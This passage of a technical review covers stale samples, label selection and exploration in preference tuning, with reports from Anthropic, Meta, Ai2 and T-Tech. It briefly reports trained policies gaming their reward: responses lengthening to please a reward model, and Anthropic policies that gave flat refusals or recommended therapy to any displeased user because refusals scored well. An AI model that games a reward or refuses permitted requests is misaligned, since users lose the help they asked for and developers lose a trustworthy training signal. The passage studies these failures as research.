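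Their rule also limits how many refreshes a longer interval can save. If doubling the interval means halving the learning rate, the policy moves about as far between refreshes as before, so it needs about as many refreshes to move the same distance from its starting point.

The thresholds do not apply to every method. The mathematics runs by Lanchantin and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so with an interval of 100, the product of the two is 10⁻⁴. That is about 30 times the level at which the GRPO runs collapsed, yet DPO trained well. The models and optimiser settings differed too, but other experiments also suggest that DPO tolerates old samples unusually well.

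### Which losses tolerate old samples

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The policy generated enough summaries for N updates at a time, with N from 1 to 64, and a fixed reward model labelled them. The researchers measured quality with a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement.

With PPO, N = 2 worked about as well as N = 1, and results got worse as N increased further. The old samples mainly slowed training. At any given KL divergence from the starting model, the win rate was about the same for every N, but runs with older samples did not move as far from that model.

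PPO did best when every sample was fresh. Online DPO lost much less as the samples got older, and it was the only method that still learned reasonably well at N = 64. Older samples also hurt larger policies less. The policy with 2.8 billion parameters came close to the best result even at N = 64, which meant only four rounds of sampling in a run of 256 updates.

PPO and GRPO correct for old samples with importance weights, multiplying each sample's influence by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. In practice they do this token by token and cap the effect, but the problem is easier to see with whole responses. Suppose the original policy in the email example writes 100 responses, and one ideal update then raises the new-date reply's probability from 1 to 15 per cent. If the batch contained one new-date reply, it would now count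 15 times and each excuse about 0.7 times, so the 100 samples would be worth only about 32 equally weighted ones.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, call this smaller number the effective sample size. They found that a sharp fall in it reliably predicts erratic gradient estimates. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and it kept training stable with samples 128 updates old. DPO uses no importance weights, which may partly explain why it tolerates old samples. But fine-tuning on the better of two samples uses none either, and it did badly with old samples in the experiments by Noukhovitch and colleagues, who suspect that the contrast between chosen and rejected responses also helps DPO.

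Much of the 2026 work on old samples concerns reinforcement learning with checkable answers, not preference pairs. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a loss designed for old samples matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming. This suggests that poor results with old samples are due more to particular algorithms than to the age of the samples.

### Time saved by working in parallel

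When developers refresh the samples at every update, the generating model cannot start on the next batch until the update finishes, and the update cannot start until the slowest response is complete. Lambert describes this as a common problem with reasoning models, which can take far longer to answer one prompt than the others.

With a longer interval, the generating model stays the same for s updates, so developers can sample and label all the responses for those updates at once, on as many machines as they have. With s = 100 and 64 problems per update, they can process 6,400 problems in parallel. Developers can also generate the next batch while training on the previous one. This keeps the processors for both generation and training in use, but every sample is slightly out of date.

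Noukhovitch and colleagues measured the time saved by overlapping sampling and training, using online DPO and samples one update old. A chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B had a win rate of 57.2 per cent either way, and overlapping cut its training time by 38 per cent. On school mathematics, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.6 per cent with overlapping and 52.2 per cent without, and training time fell by 41 per cent, from 218 minutes to 129. The paper reports the mathematics run as 68 per cent faster, which is the increase in speed.

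They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter summariser 25 per cent faster, but part of that gain came from the much quicker generation software used in the overlapping version. Both chatbot runs used the same software, so that comparison better isolates the effect of overlapping. The researchers expect that well-optimised software for alternating between generation and training would beat their own set-up, so these savings may not hold elsewhere.

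Developers can save more time if they accept more drift. When training was the slower step, Noukhovitch and colleagues sampled four summaries per post instead of two and trained on the best and worst. This reached the same win rate about 2.5 times as fast as alternating between sampling and training, but at a higher KL divergence. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) reports speedups of four times or more with an algorithm designed to learn from old samples, on tasks that included preference tuning.

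Some developers already choose longer intervals. *CoRe* (2026) describes a system that rewrites video search queries and builds its preference pairs once per training phase. Copying new weights to the generating model takes seconds, but the system makes tens of thousands of updates a week. *Humanline* (2025) refreshes its samples after every 1,024 prompts and reports that sampling at every step was slower, cost more and gave worse results.

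### Falling entropy and changing length

As a side effect, entropy also fell substantially whenever Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the samples in their mathematics runs, with both DPO and GRPO. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and it is zero if the model is certain of the next token. The run that never refreshed showed no fall, but its trained policy may have lost entropy too. The researchers measured entropy on samples from the generating model, which never changed in that run.

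Low entropy makes samples more alike, so fewer prompts have both a right and a wrong answer to pair. Adding a reward for high entropy did not reliably solve the problem. Entropy fell less in the instruction-following runs, perhaps because a reward model gives graded scores while a checker only marks answers right or wrong.

In instruction following, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. The researchers limited this effect by correcting for length when choosing which saved model to keep. In mathematics, responses could become so short that performance fell, depending on the reference model.

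### Evidence on updating the reference model

In their mathematics experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model whenever they refreshed the generating model. When they kept the original reference instead, online DPO's responses became shorter and rewards on held-out problems fell. Short solutions were more likely than long ones to be correct early in training, so the policy learned to write shorter solutions and eventually made them too short. In the instruction-following experiments, they kept the original reference in every run and did not see this collapse in length and reward.

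Kim and colleagues advise keeping the original reference model to avoid compounding the rewards. The mathematics result seems to contradict this advice, but compounding does less harm when a checker scores the answers, because all correct answers get the same score.

Kim and colleagues also assume that each update is exact. An exact update against the original reference can't reduce the average reward below the starting model's, so the shrinking solutions must come from imperfect training. The experiment therefore shows that real training can fail before it reaches the outcome they predict for ideal training.

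*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* offers one explanation of how a fixed reference can cause trouble when the aim is the highest possible reward. It analyses REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. In a simple model with a separate adjustable score for each response, each step changes a response's score in proportion to

π(y | x) × (r(x, y) − average reward).

Common responses therefore gain quickly even if they are only fairly good. In the email example, the first step raises the bare apology's score 2.75 times as much as the new-date reply's, although the new-date reply has three times the reward. The new-date reply still becomes more likely here, but in less favourable cases a fairly good response takes probability from the best one while the average reward keeps rising. Once the best response is rare, it has little effect on training and progress stalls.

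A KL penalty towards the original model does not prevent this. A penalty strong enough to protect the best response also keeps the policy from improving much, while one weak enough to allow improvement acts too late. The paper constructs a case in which the starting model gives the best response at least a sixth of the time, yet the number of steps REINFORCE needs grows exponentially as the allowed error shrinks. Regularly moving the reference to the latest policy lets the penalty stay strong without stopping progress, because each stage only has to improve the policy a little. The number of steps then grows roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the allowed shortfall in reward.

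This is a worst case for a different algorithm, so it may not explain what went wrong in the DPO runs. A fixed reference also doesn't always fail in mathematics. The GRPO runs by Lanchantin and colleagues kept the original reference and did about as well as online DPO, though their KL weight was only 0.001, so the reference had little influence.

Some results outside mathematics also support updating the reference. *BPO* (2024) penalises divergence from whichever model generated the latest samples, and it beat offline and online versions of DPO on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. Its fully on-policy version was unstable until the researchers trained several sets of adapter weights together. Using a moving average of the policy as the reference did not stabilise it. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) proposes updating the reference even when the preference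 pairs are fixed, to limit overoptimisation.

Updating the reference is riskier when labels are noisy, because the new reference carries one round's mistakes into the next, as *TPMM-DPO* warns. The case for updating is therefore strongest for mathematics with a reliable checker. For human preferences, keeping the original reference seems the safer default, although *BPO* shows that updating it can work.

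### Large rounds and slow human labels

These experiments suggest that refreshing after every update is rarely necessary. But most of the intervals tested are far shorter than a round of human labelling. The instruction-following runs lasted up to 1,500 updates, so refreshing every ten updates meant as many as 150 refreshes. If developers spread the same training over five rounds, they would make 300 updates between refreshes, three times the 100-update interval at which training was already unstable.

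The four-round summarising run by Noukhovitch and colleagues is closer to normal practice, and they compare their larger values of N to Meta's rounds of labelling for Llama 3.1. *BPO* also tested infrequent labelling while holding the total preference data constant. With an annotation frequency of two, it clearly beat offline DPO and at least matched on-policy DPO. Because BPO also changes the reference model, the result does not show how much worse ordinary DPO would perform with such infrequent refreshes.

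A few large rounds can also be competitive with online training in mathematics. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rounds of DPO on checked answers. The model averaged 48.2 per cent on five benchmarks, compared with 47.0 to 48.8 per cent for three models trained with online methods. Different teams built these models, so the comparison does not show that how often the samples are refreshed makes no difference.

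All of these experiments used machine labels, which arrive almost immediately, but human labels can take days. Developers can pause training while they wait, which keeps the samples fresh but delays the project, or keep training on older pairs, which makes the new samples out of date before their labels arrive. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested using the waiting time to make two or three updates on each batch. This raised the win rate of their two smaller models for the same number of samples, but all the models drifted further from the starting point.

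Frequent refreshes also divide a labelling budget into small batches. For example, 1,500 updates with 32 pairs each would use up to 48,000 labelled pairs. A reward model can label as many samples as developers want. Human labels cost more, and people disagree more, so a small batch of their labels may be too noisy to improve the policy. The theorem by Kim and colleagues similarly guarantees progress only if each batch is large enough. With human labels, a few large rounds may therefore work better than many small ones, even if the samples are older.

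Refreshing the samples could help more when people label them, because people can correct new faults that a fixed reward model would keep missing. Experiments with a fixed reward model might therefore underestimate how much developers lose by waiting too long between rounds.

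## Experiments on choosing which responses to label

Developers who can get only a few labels can try to choose better pairs to label. Most recipes already sample several responses to each prompt, so developers have some choice about which two to send to the labeller.

### When a label adds little

A label is wasted if the two responses are the same, as they are in 82 per cent of random pairs from the original policy in the email example. Real models rarely repeat a long answer word for word, but they often write two that differ only in phrasing. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking whether a passage about water-rich foods is positive or negative. One pair of samples was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which gives the labeller no real choice, unlike another pair, "positive" and "Neutral."

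A label also adds little if the outcome is easy to predict. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive a formula that covers both problems. The information in one comparison is roughly proportional to

p(1 − p) × (size of g)²,

where p is the probability that the labeller prefers the first response, and g measures how differently the two rewards respond to changes in the model's weights. For two nearly identical responses, g is close to zero. The other factor, p(1 − p), is 0.25 for evenly matched responses but only 0.045 for the new-date reply and the excuse, whose rewards differ by three points. A good pair therefore contains two responses of similar quality that differ in substance.

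Before labelling, developers can only estimate p. If a reward model's estimate is 50 per cent, either people are split or the model has not yet learned which response is better. An ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same labels, can help distinguish the two cases. If every member predicts 50 per cent, people are probably split. If half predict 90 per cent and half predict 10, the existing labels do not establish which response is better, and a new label would help.

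### Uncertainty-guided selection

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a training system around this idea. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, and used 200,000 prompts in batches of 64. They simulated the labeller with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Each choice was drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the response with the higher reward score sometimes lost.

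They compared four ways of collecting labels:

| Method | Source of the responses | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Policy from the previous round | Every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels |
| Continuous | Current policy, random pair | After every batch |
| Uncertainty-guided | Current policy, pair chosen by an ensemble | After every batch |

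The periodic method retrained both the reward model and the policy from their starting points in each round, using all the labels so far. The uncertainty-guided method repeated these steps:

1. Sample 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, drawing every token from the five most likely.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs per prompt, have 100 ensemble members predict the probability that the first response wins.
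3. Send the labeller the pair whose predictions have the largest variance.
4. Update the reward model, the ensemble and the policy.

The ensemble members share one large network and differ only in small networks added at the end, so the ensemble increases the number of parameters by less than 5 per cent.

The simulated labeller also judged each trained model against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. All three methods that used fresh samples did much better than offline training, and the uncertainty-guided method did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline training with 200,000.

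That tenfold saving comes from the whole system, not from selection alone. The two methods that updated after every batch also trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses and on extra prompts that the labeller never saw, while offline training used random pairs. Comparing the continuous and uncertainty-guided methods shows the effect of selection more clearly, because they differ mainly in which pair the labeller sees. Selection helped there too, but the same model labelled the pairs and judged the results, so some of the improvement may be specific to that model's preferences.

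Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving at one million labels. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. According to the fitted curves, offline training would need a billion labels to match the uncertainty-guided method with a million. The experiment stopped at 200,000, so this extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. For the saving to grow from about 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b has to stay about 2.2 times as large for the uncertainty-guided method as for offline training. The curve also assumes that the win rate approaches 100 per cent. If a 9-billion-parameter model reaches its limits sooner, the projection fails.

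### The late collapse of continuous training

In earlier versions of continuous training, the model improved for a while and then collapsed. Using a model saved before the collapse or lowering the learning rate limited the damage, but both gave worse results than the researchers' eventual solution, which they call an affirmative nudge.

In their system, the reward model predicts the probability p that the first response in a pair beats the second. The policy update then changes the first response's log-probability in proportion to p − ½ and the second's in proportion to ½ − p. For the new-date reply and the excuse, p is 0.95, so the two signals are +0.45 and −0.45. The nudge adds a small positive number to both signals, so a nudge of 0.05 would make them +0.50 and −0.40.

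One possible explanation is that pushing one sampled response up and the other down equally can move probability away from both and towards text that no one has checked. Plain DPO can have a similar effect, which Pang and colleagues countered with their extra term. The KL penalty may not have prevented the problem here because it measured divergence from a moving average of recent policies, which drifts with the policy.

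The researchers also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. Their best version did better than offline training but was not competitive with the full system. This result is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' argument that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them.

### Sampling beyond the current policy

PILAF, the method proposed by Feng and colleagues, changes how the model samples responses. Half the time, both responses come from the current policy. The rest of the time, one comes from each of two altered policies:

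π₊ ∝ π × (π / π_ref)^β

π₋ ∝ π × (π / π_ref)^(−β)

The first goes further in the direction that training has already moved the policy, while the second goes part of the way back towards the reference model. Sampling from either requires running both models, which raises the average computation needed for sampling by half.

After one update in the email example, π₊ writes the new-date reply 72 per cent of the time. With β = 1, π₋ is the original policy, which writes it 1 per cent of the time. A pair with one reply from each policy contains the new-date reply and a different reply about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for two samples from the current policy.

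Many of these comparisons have predictable outcomes, which seems to conflict with the formula for information, but the theory behind PILAF accounts for this. DPO learns less from each lopsided pair, so PILAF draws more of them to compensate. In its exact form, PILAF draws a pair that the policy rates three points apart about 5.5 times as often, relative to an evenly matched pair, as ordinary sampling would. Feng and colleagues prove that the average DPO update then points approximately in the direction that most improves the true KL-penalised objective.

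They tested PILAF by tuning Llama 3.1 8B for helpfulness and harmlessness, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller. In the first round the policy and the reference model are identical, so PILAF makes no difference. These are the results after the second:

| Source of each pair | Reward | KL divergence | Reward − 0.1 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples from the policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
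| Best and worst of eight, by DPO's implied reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| One from the policy, one from the reference model | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40 per cent less training. Feng and colleagues count this as a saving in labels too, but the labeller judged all the pairs at the start of the round, so developers would save labels only if they knew in advance how many they needed. In a second experiment, which refreshed the samples at every update, PILAF and ordinary sampling reached almost the same final reward (−4.88 and −4.96), but PILAF's KL divergence was lower (15.4 against 21.5).

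### Small margins or large ones

With DPO, developers can use the policy's implied rewards to estimate which pairs are close, without training an ensemble. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, sampled eight responses per prompt from a model based on Llama 3 8B, which gave 28 possible pairs. They used PairRM to label the pair with the smallest difference in implied reward, the pair with the largest, or a random pair.

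The smallest margins gave the best results and the largest gave the worst, whether PairRM or GPT-4 judged the final models. The policy's implied rewards identified the winner in only 55 per cent of the small-margin pairs, compared with 63 per cent of the large-margin pairs, so there were more errors for the labels to correct. Over three rounds of 5,000 labels each, random selection raised the win rate at first but it then fell, while small-margin selection kept improving the model.

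The researchers also tried three ways of dividing a fixed number of labels among the three rounds. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate was 13.5 per cent when the early rounds had the most labels, 13.1 per cent when all rounds had the same number and 12.1 per cent when the late rounds had the most. PairRM's scores were slightly higher for equal rounds. These results are evidence against leaving most of the labels for the end, but the other two schedules are too close to rank.

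Selecting pairs with small margins has a weakness, because two nearly identical responses also have a small margin. The ensemble method avoids this, since its members would all agree on a prediction of about 50 per cent for such a pair.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests a rule that does the opposite. The rule selects the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest implied margins. Across four models of up to 7 billion parameters and judges as strong as GPT-5, it had no consistent advantage over random selection. When GPT-5 mini judged harmlessness, random selection's win rate was 3 to 19 percentage points higher for all three models tested. The rule also lengthened each cycle from 9 seconds to 181. Its main benefit was to prevent some training runs with weaker models from collapsing.

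Yang and colleagues found that choosing pairs with large margins did worse than choosing at random, so this failure is weak evidence against other selection rules. It does show that random pairs are a strong baseline, and that the computing a selection rule needs can cost more than the labels it saves.

### Choosing prompts

Selecting among 16 responses still requires generating all 16. DOTA, a method Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), chooses prompts before generating responses to them. It first samples responses to 3 per cent of the prompts to learn which prompts lead to similar preference pairs. It then clusters all the prompts and repeatedly picks a cluster, generates pairs for some of its prompts, labels the pairs and updates the cluster's score.

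The score of a pair is

log π(rejected | x) − log π(chosen | x),

which is high if the model is more likely to write the worse response. The method favours clusters with high average scores but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried, a standard technique for what statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for three rounds, with a reward model as the labeller. Computing is in exaFLOPs, or billions of billions of arithmetic operations:

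| Prompts used in each round | Computing | Average on tests with fixed answers | Average on open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19.8 | 42.4% | 62.0% |
| Random 30% | 5.8 | 39.3% | 57.2% |
| 30% chosen by DOTA | 6.0 | 42.8% | 61.9% |

DOTA matched full training with about a third of the computing. Random selection reduces computing just as much, since the saving comes from using fewer prompts, but it loses accuracy that DOTA keeps. Drawing equally from every cluster scored only 39.7 per cent on the tests with fixed answers, so the gain depends on choosing the right clusters.

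The justification for the score is less convincing than the results. Zhang and colleagues argue that a larger log-ratio produces a larger update, but the size of an update depends on how quickly the ratio changes with the model's weights, and the ratio's value does not determine that rate. The score also tends to be higher when the chosen response is longer, because each extra token lowers a response's probability.

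DOTA uses the same labeller for every pair it generates. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) sends the labeller only the prompts on which an ensemble disagrees about the best of 20 responses, and the ensemble labels the rest. With Llama 3 8B, AERO scored 44.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 after 18,300 labels. An earlier ensemble method, SEA, needed 27,300 labels to reach the same score, and online DPO with random pairs scored 40.5 per cent with 38,400. These results come from single runs. With a smaller model, sending prompts to the labeller at random, but equally often, did worse than choosing them by disagreement at every label budget over three runs.

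### Optimistic exploration

No selection rule can find the best response if that response is too rare to appear among 16 or 20 samples. Optimistic methods are meant to make such responses more common. They treat a response with an uncertain reward as about as good as the evidence allows, so the policy produces more like it, and labelling those responses then shows which ones are as good as assumed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) applies a related idea to selection, choosing which pairs to label by using upper bounds on the probability that one response beats another.

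Calculating the uncertainty of every possible text is impractical. Exploratory preference optimization (XPO) and two similar methods, SELM and VPO, instead add a bonus to the training loss. In the theoretical version used by SELM and VPO, the reward model minimises

(error in predicting the labels) − κ × (highest KL-penalised objective that any policy could achieve),

where κ sets the size of the bonus. The second term favours reward functions under which some policy would do very well.

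Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that with the usual KL penalty this bonus has no effect on the policy. This is because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt raises the highest achievable objective by the same constant, but changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so training can increase the bonus without making any rare response more likely. With several other divergence penalties, the bonus discourages exploration by pulling the policy back towards the reference model.

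Li and colleagues acknowledge that the criticism applies more to the theory than to the methods as implemented. In practice, XPO and SELM lower the probability of responses typical of the reference model, which leaves more probability for others. Li and colleagues propose a family of bonuses that includes the ones implemented in XPO and SELM, and prove that it encourages exploration.

The gains were small on ordinary prompts. After three rounds with Llama 3 8B, iterative DPO had a win rate of 73.1 per cent over the starting model. The three existing bonuses scored between 71.6 and 74.2 per cent, and the new ones between 74.3 and 75.0. The gains were larger on mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in two attempts. After training on 12,000 of these with DPO, the model solved 56.9 per cent of test problems at least once in 16 tries. With the new bonuses, it solved between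 61.9 and 62.8 per cent. This fits the coverage argument, since good responses to these problems are rare.

Li and Yan criticise how VPO chooses which responses to compare. VPO measures uncertainty relative to a fixed baseline but draws both responses from the exploring policy. In their three-response example, it can therefore keep comparing the two bad responses without learning how they rank against the good one.

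XPO and SELM draw one response from the reference model, which fixes that case but fails when the reference model usually writes poor responses. The exploring policy's response then nearly always wins, so the label is predictable. Li and Yan suggest comparing a response from the latest policy with one from the previous policy, so that the baseline improves too. They prove that this avoids the exponentially long delays, but only for a fixed set of responses to a single prompt.

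*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) argues that existing exploration bonuses are unreliable when labels are limited, and proposes a bonus calculated from past data.

### Dependence on simulated labellers

All the labels in these experiments came from models, which don't tire and which apply the same standard to every response. Some were also perfectly consistent. For example, the labeller in AERO always prefers the response with the higher score, however small the difference. Singhal and colleagues call tests with noisy or real human feedback an important next step. Asghari and colleagues used a more realistic labeller that chooses with some randomness, but its errors are independent and follow exactly the formula that the reward model assumes.

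The gains could be smaller with human labels if selection favours pairs that people find difficult. Stiennon and colleagues recorded agreement rates of 80 per cent on easier pairs and 65 per cent on harder ones. If labellers make mistakes independently, each would be right about 89 per cent of the time on the easier pairs and 77 per cent on the harder ones. A label on a harder pair would then carry roughly half as much information as a label on an easier one. A method that needs a tenth as many labels would still come out ahead after that loss, but one that needs 40 per cent fewer might not.

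The risk depends on the selection rule. Small-margin selection probably produces harder pairs, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored differences in difficulty when counting costs. An ensemble may select easier pairs, replacing "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." with two responses that people can tell apart.

Zhang and colleagues compared their model judges with people on 300 pairs and found about 97 per cent agreement. But these pairs came from tests of finished models, so the result is only weak evidence of how reliably people would label the pairs that a selection rule picks for training.

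Collecting 20,000 human labels in batches of 64 would also mean waiting for labellers more than 300 times. Larger batches would mean fewer waits, but the ensemble would then choose thousands of pairs before learning from any of them, and many of those pairs might address the same uncertainty.

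## What developers report from their own training rounds

Developers of widely used models have run the cycle with real labellers, and with larger models and more data than most academic experiments use. Their reports show what works at a realistic scale, but are weaker evidence about why it works, because developers usually change several things between rounds, run few controlled comparisons and choose which results to publish.

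### Anthropic's weekly updates

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained assistants of up to 52 billion parameters on human labels. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and asked it for help with any task that involved text. At each turn they saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation with it. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of the two.

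Anthropic selected workers by spot-checking their writing, reasoning that people who write well also judge responses well. It did not filter them by how often they agreed with its researchers, and it later found that agreement was only about 63 per cent. The workers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work.

Anthropic's comparisons came from three successive sources. The first was a starting model trained to behave as if its prompt contained examples of good conversations. For the second, Anthropic drew several responses from that model, usually 16, and used a preference model (its term for a reward model) to choose which to show. The third was a series of policies trained with reinforcement learning, which Anthropic updated roughly weekly for about five weeks.

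| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons | Accuracy of the final preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best of several samples | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Weekly policies | 22,000 | None | 67% |

In each weekly round, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new preference models on the mixture and then trained new policies against those. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they gave the workers several versions at once, which also let them compare the versions directly.

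Workers clearly preferred the resulting model to one trained only on data from the first two sources. But the newer model had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a fairer test. They trained two 52-billion-parameter models for helpfulness with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the starting model, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Workers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

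This is unusually good evidence for a developer's report, because people supplied the labels and both models had the same number. It shows that data from better models can be more useful than the same amount of data from the starting model. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, since a third of the mixture came from picking the best of several samples, which doesn't require retraining the policy. The researchers also expected their workforce to have improved during the project, which would favour the later labels. The test compared only one training run of each kind.

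### Why later comparisons were harder to predict

The accuracies in the table are all for the last preference model. It was trained on data from all three sources, but it still predicted the workers' choices less accurately as the responses improved.

Bai and colleagues give three reasons why very good responses are hard to rank. Judging between two sophisticated answers may take more ability. Very good responses are also rarer in the data, so the preference model has fewer to learn from. Finally, two very good responses tend to have similar scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, even a perfect predictor is right only 74 per cent of the time when two rewards differ by 1.05, and 67 per cent when they differ by 0.71. A shrinking gap between scores could therefore explain the whole fall in accuracy.

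The researchers considered the decline a good sign, because it meant the new data contained distinctions a model could not learn from the old data. But labellers face the same difficulty, as Stiennon and colleagues found when both summaries came from the same policy.

### What the harmlessness labels left out

The weekly rounds collected no harmlessness data. In the earlier harmlessness data, workers had picked the more harmful response at each turn, so the conversations tended to get worse. The model could learn from this data what to avoid, but the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, such as one that explained the problem and tried to change the person's mind.

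A flat refusal was enough to earn a high score. At one stage, many policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Anthropic reduced the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to have workers pick the best response. More rounds under the original instructions would probably not have supplied the missing examples of good responses, because workers would have kept steering conversations away from them.

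### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta ran a similar cycle on a larger scale. According to its 2023 report on Llama 2, the company collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses from different variants of the model, sampled at different temperatures to make them more varied. They also recorded how much better the chosen response was.

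Meta kept collecting labels because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses unlike those it trained on. Responses changed with each new version of Llama 2, so Meta gathered comparisons of the latest version's responses before training the next. As the model improved, annotators more often reported that one response was only negligibly better or that they were unsure. This is consistent with the fall in accuracy at Anthropic.

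Meta used rejection sampling for the first four versions, which means drawing several responses, picking the one with the highest reward and fine-tuning the model on it. In the last version it added PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. At first, each round used only the previous version's best responses, and some skills got worse. The third version, for example, was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions, which helped.

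Meta reported in 2024 that it took Llama 3 through six rounds. In each round, it collected new comparisons, trained a reward model, fine-tuned the language model on selected responses and then ran DPO. The two responses in a comparison came from different models, some trained for particular skills such as coding. Annotators could also edit the response they preferred, and the edited version then ranked above the chosen and rejected responses. The edited responses were partly written by people, so the data was not purely on-policy.

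Meta trained its reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but for DPO it used mainly the latest batches, which came from the best models of the previous round. This makes sense because a reward model has to score responses of every quality, so old comparisons remain useful. DPO changes the probabilities of the particular responses in its data, so it gains less from responses the policy no longer produces.

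Neither Llama report compares training in rounds with training on the same number of labels collected all at once, as Anthropic did. The improvement from version to version reflects more labels, better fine-tuning data and changes in method as well as fresher samples.

### Replacing human labels in an open recipe

Dong and colleagues published their recipe partly because Anthropic and Meta had not released all the data and training details needed to reproduce the companies' work. Their loop has the same structure as the companies' loops, but a reward model trained on public comparisons, rather than people, labels the samples.

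Dong and colleagues had some reason to expect this to work. An earlier project had improved a Mistral model over repeated rounds using labels from the small preference model PairRM, reaching a length-corrected win rate of 26.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. Dong and colleagues also suspected that a model trained to judge responses generalises better to unfamiliar ones than a model trained to write them. Swamy and colleagues later made a similar argument.

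The resulting model did well on chat benchmarks using only public data, so small groups can run the cycle without employing annotators. However, Dong and colleagues trained their reward model only once, so new rounds could not correct its mistakes, whereas Anthropic and Meta updated theirs with human judgements of the latest responses.

### Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, tested on-policy data while developing its Tülu 3 models. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the developers built most of their preference pairs:

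1. Choose a prompt.
2. Collect responses from four models, picked at random from a varied pool.
3. Have GPT-4o rate each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness.
4. Take the response with the highest average as the chosen one, and a random lower-rated response as the rejected one.

They then compared three datasets built from the same prompts. In the first, other models wrote every response. In the second, each pair contained one response from the supervised model they were about to tune and one from another model. The third combined both kinds of pair so that every model contributed equally. Including the model's own responses improved the average benchmark score over the first dataset.

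The pairs the developers call on-policy are therefore only half on-policy. They are still more informative than pairs where the model's own response is always rejected, because the judge could prefer either response. When the judge prefers the model's response, DPO reinforces something the model can already write.

The developers list 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs in the 8-billion-parameter model's final dataset, or about 7 per cent, as on-policy. They sampled these once, before DPO began, so the comparison supports including some of a model's own responses but doesn't test repeated rounds.

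In other tests from the same report, average scores for a selection of the data mixtures ranged only from 60.5 to 62.3. When the developers kept the data fixed and varied the settings of a length-corrected form of DPO, scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, so small differences between datasets could reflect how well the settings suited each one. Models tuned on labels from five different judges scored between 56.6 and 57.3, so the choice of judge mattered little.

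The developers also expanded a set of 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing existing responses to the same prompts in new ways. The average score hardly changed, while adding new prompts helped. This suggests that developers who run several rounds should bring in new prompts each time, but the evidence is only indirect because a new round would also produce new responses, which this test did not include.

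### T-pro 2.0

The Russian company T-Tech used fully on-policy pairs for a larger model. *T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes how its developers adapted the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 to Russian and fine-tuned it on example responses. They then drew 16 responses from the fine-tuned model for each of 100,000 prompts, scored them with their own reward model, and paired the best response to each prompt with the worst. Nine tenths of the prompts were general requests and the rest involved reasoning. The developers trained the model on these pairs with one pass of DPO and did not run a second round.

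Anthropic found in its later rounds that two random responses from a good model are often about equally good. Drawing a large number of samples deals with this problem, because the best and worst of 16 usually differ. However, Xiao and colleagues found that pairing the extremes of a large batch can give worse results than a more moderate choice. T-Tech describes its pairs as stable and informative, but does not compare them with pairs chosen in other ways.

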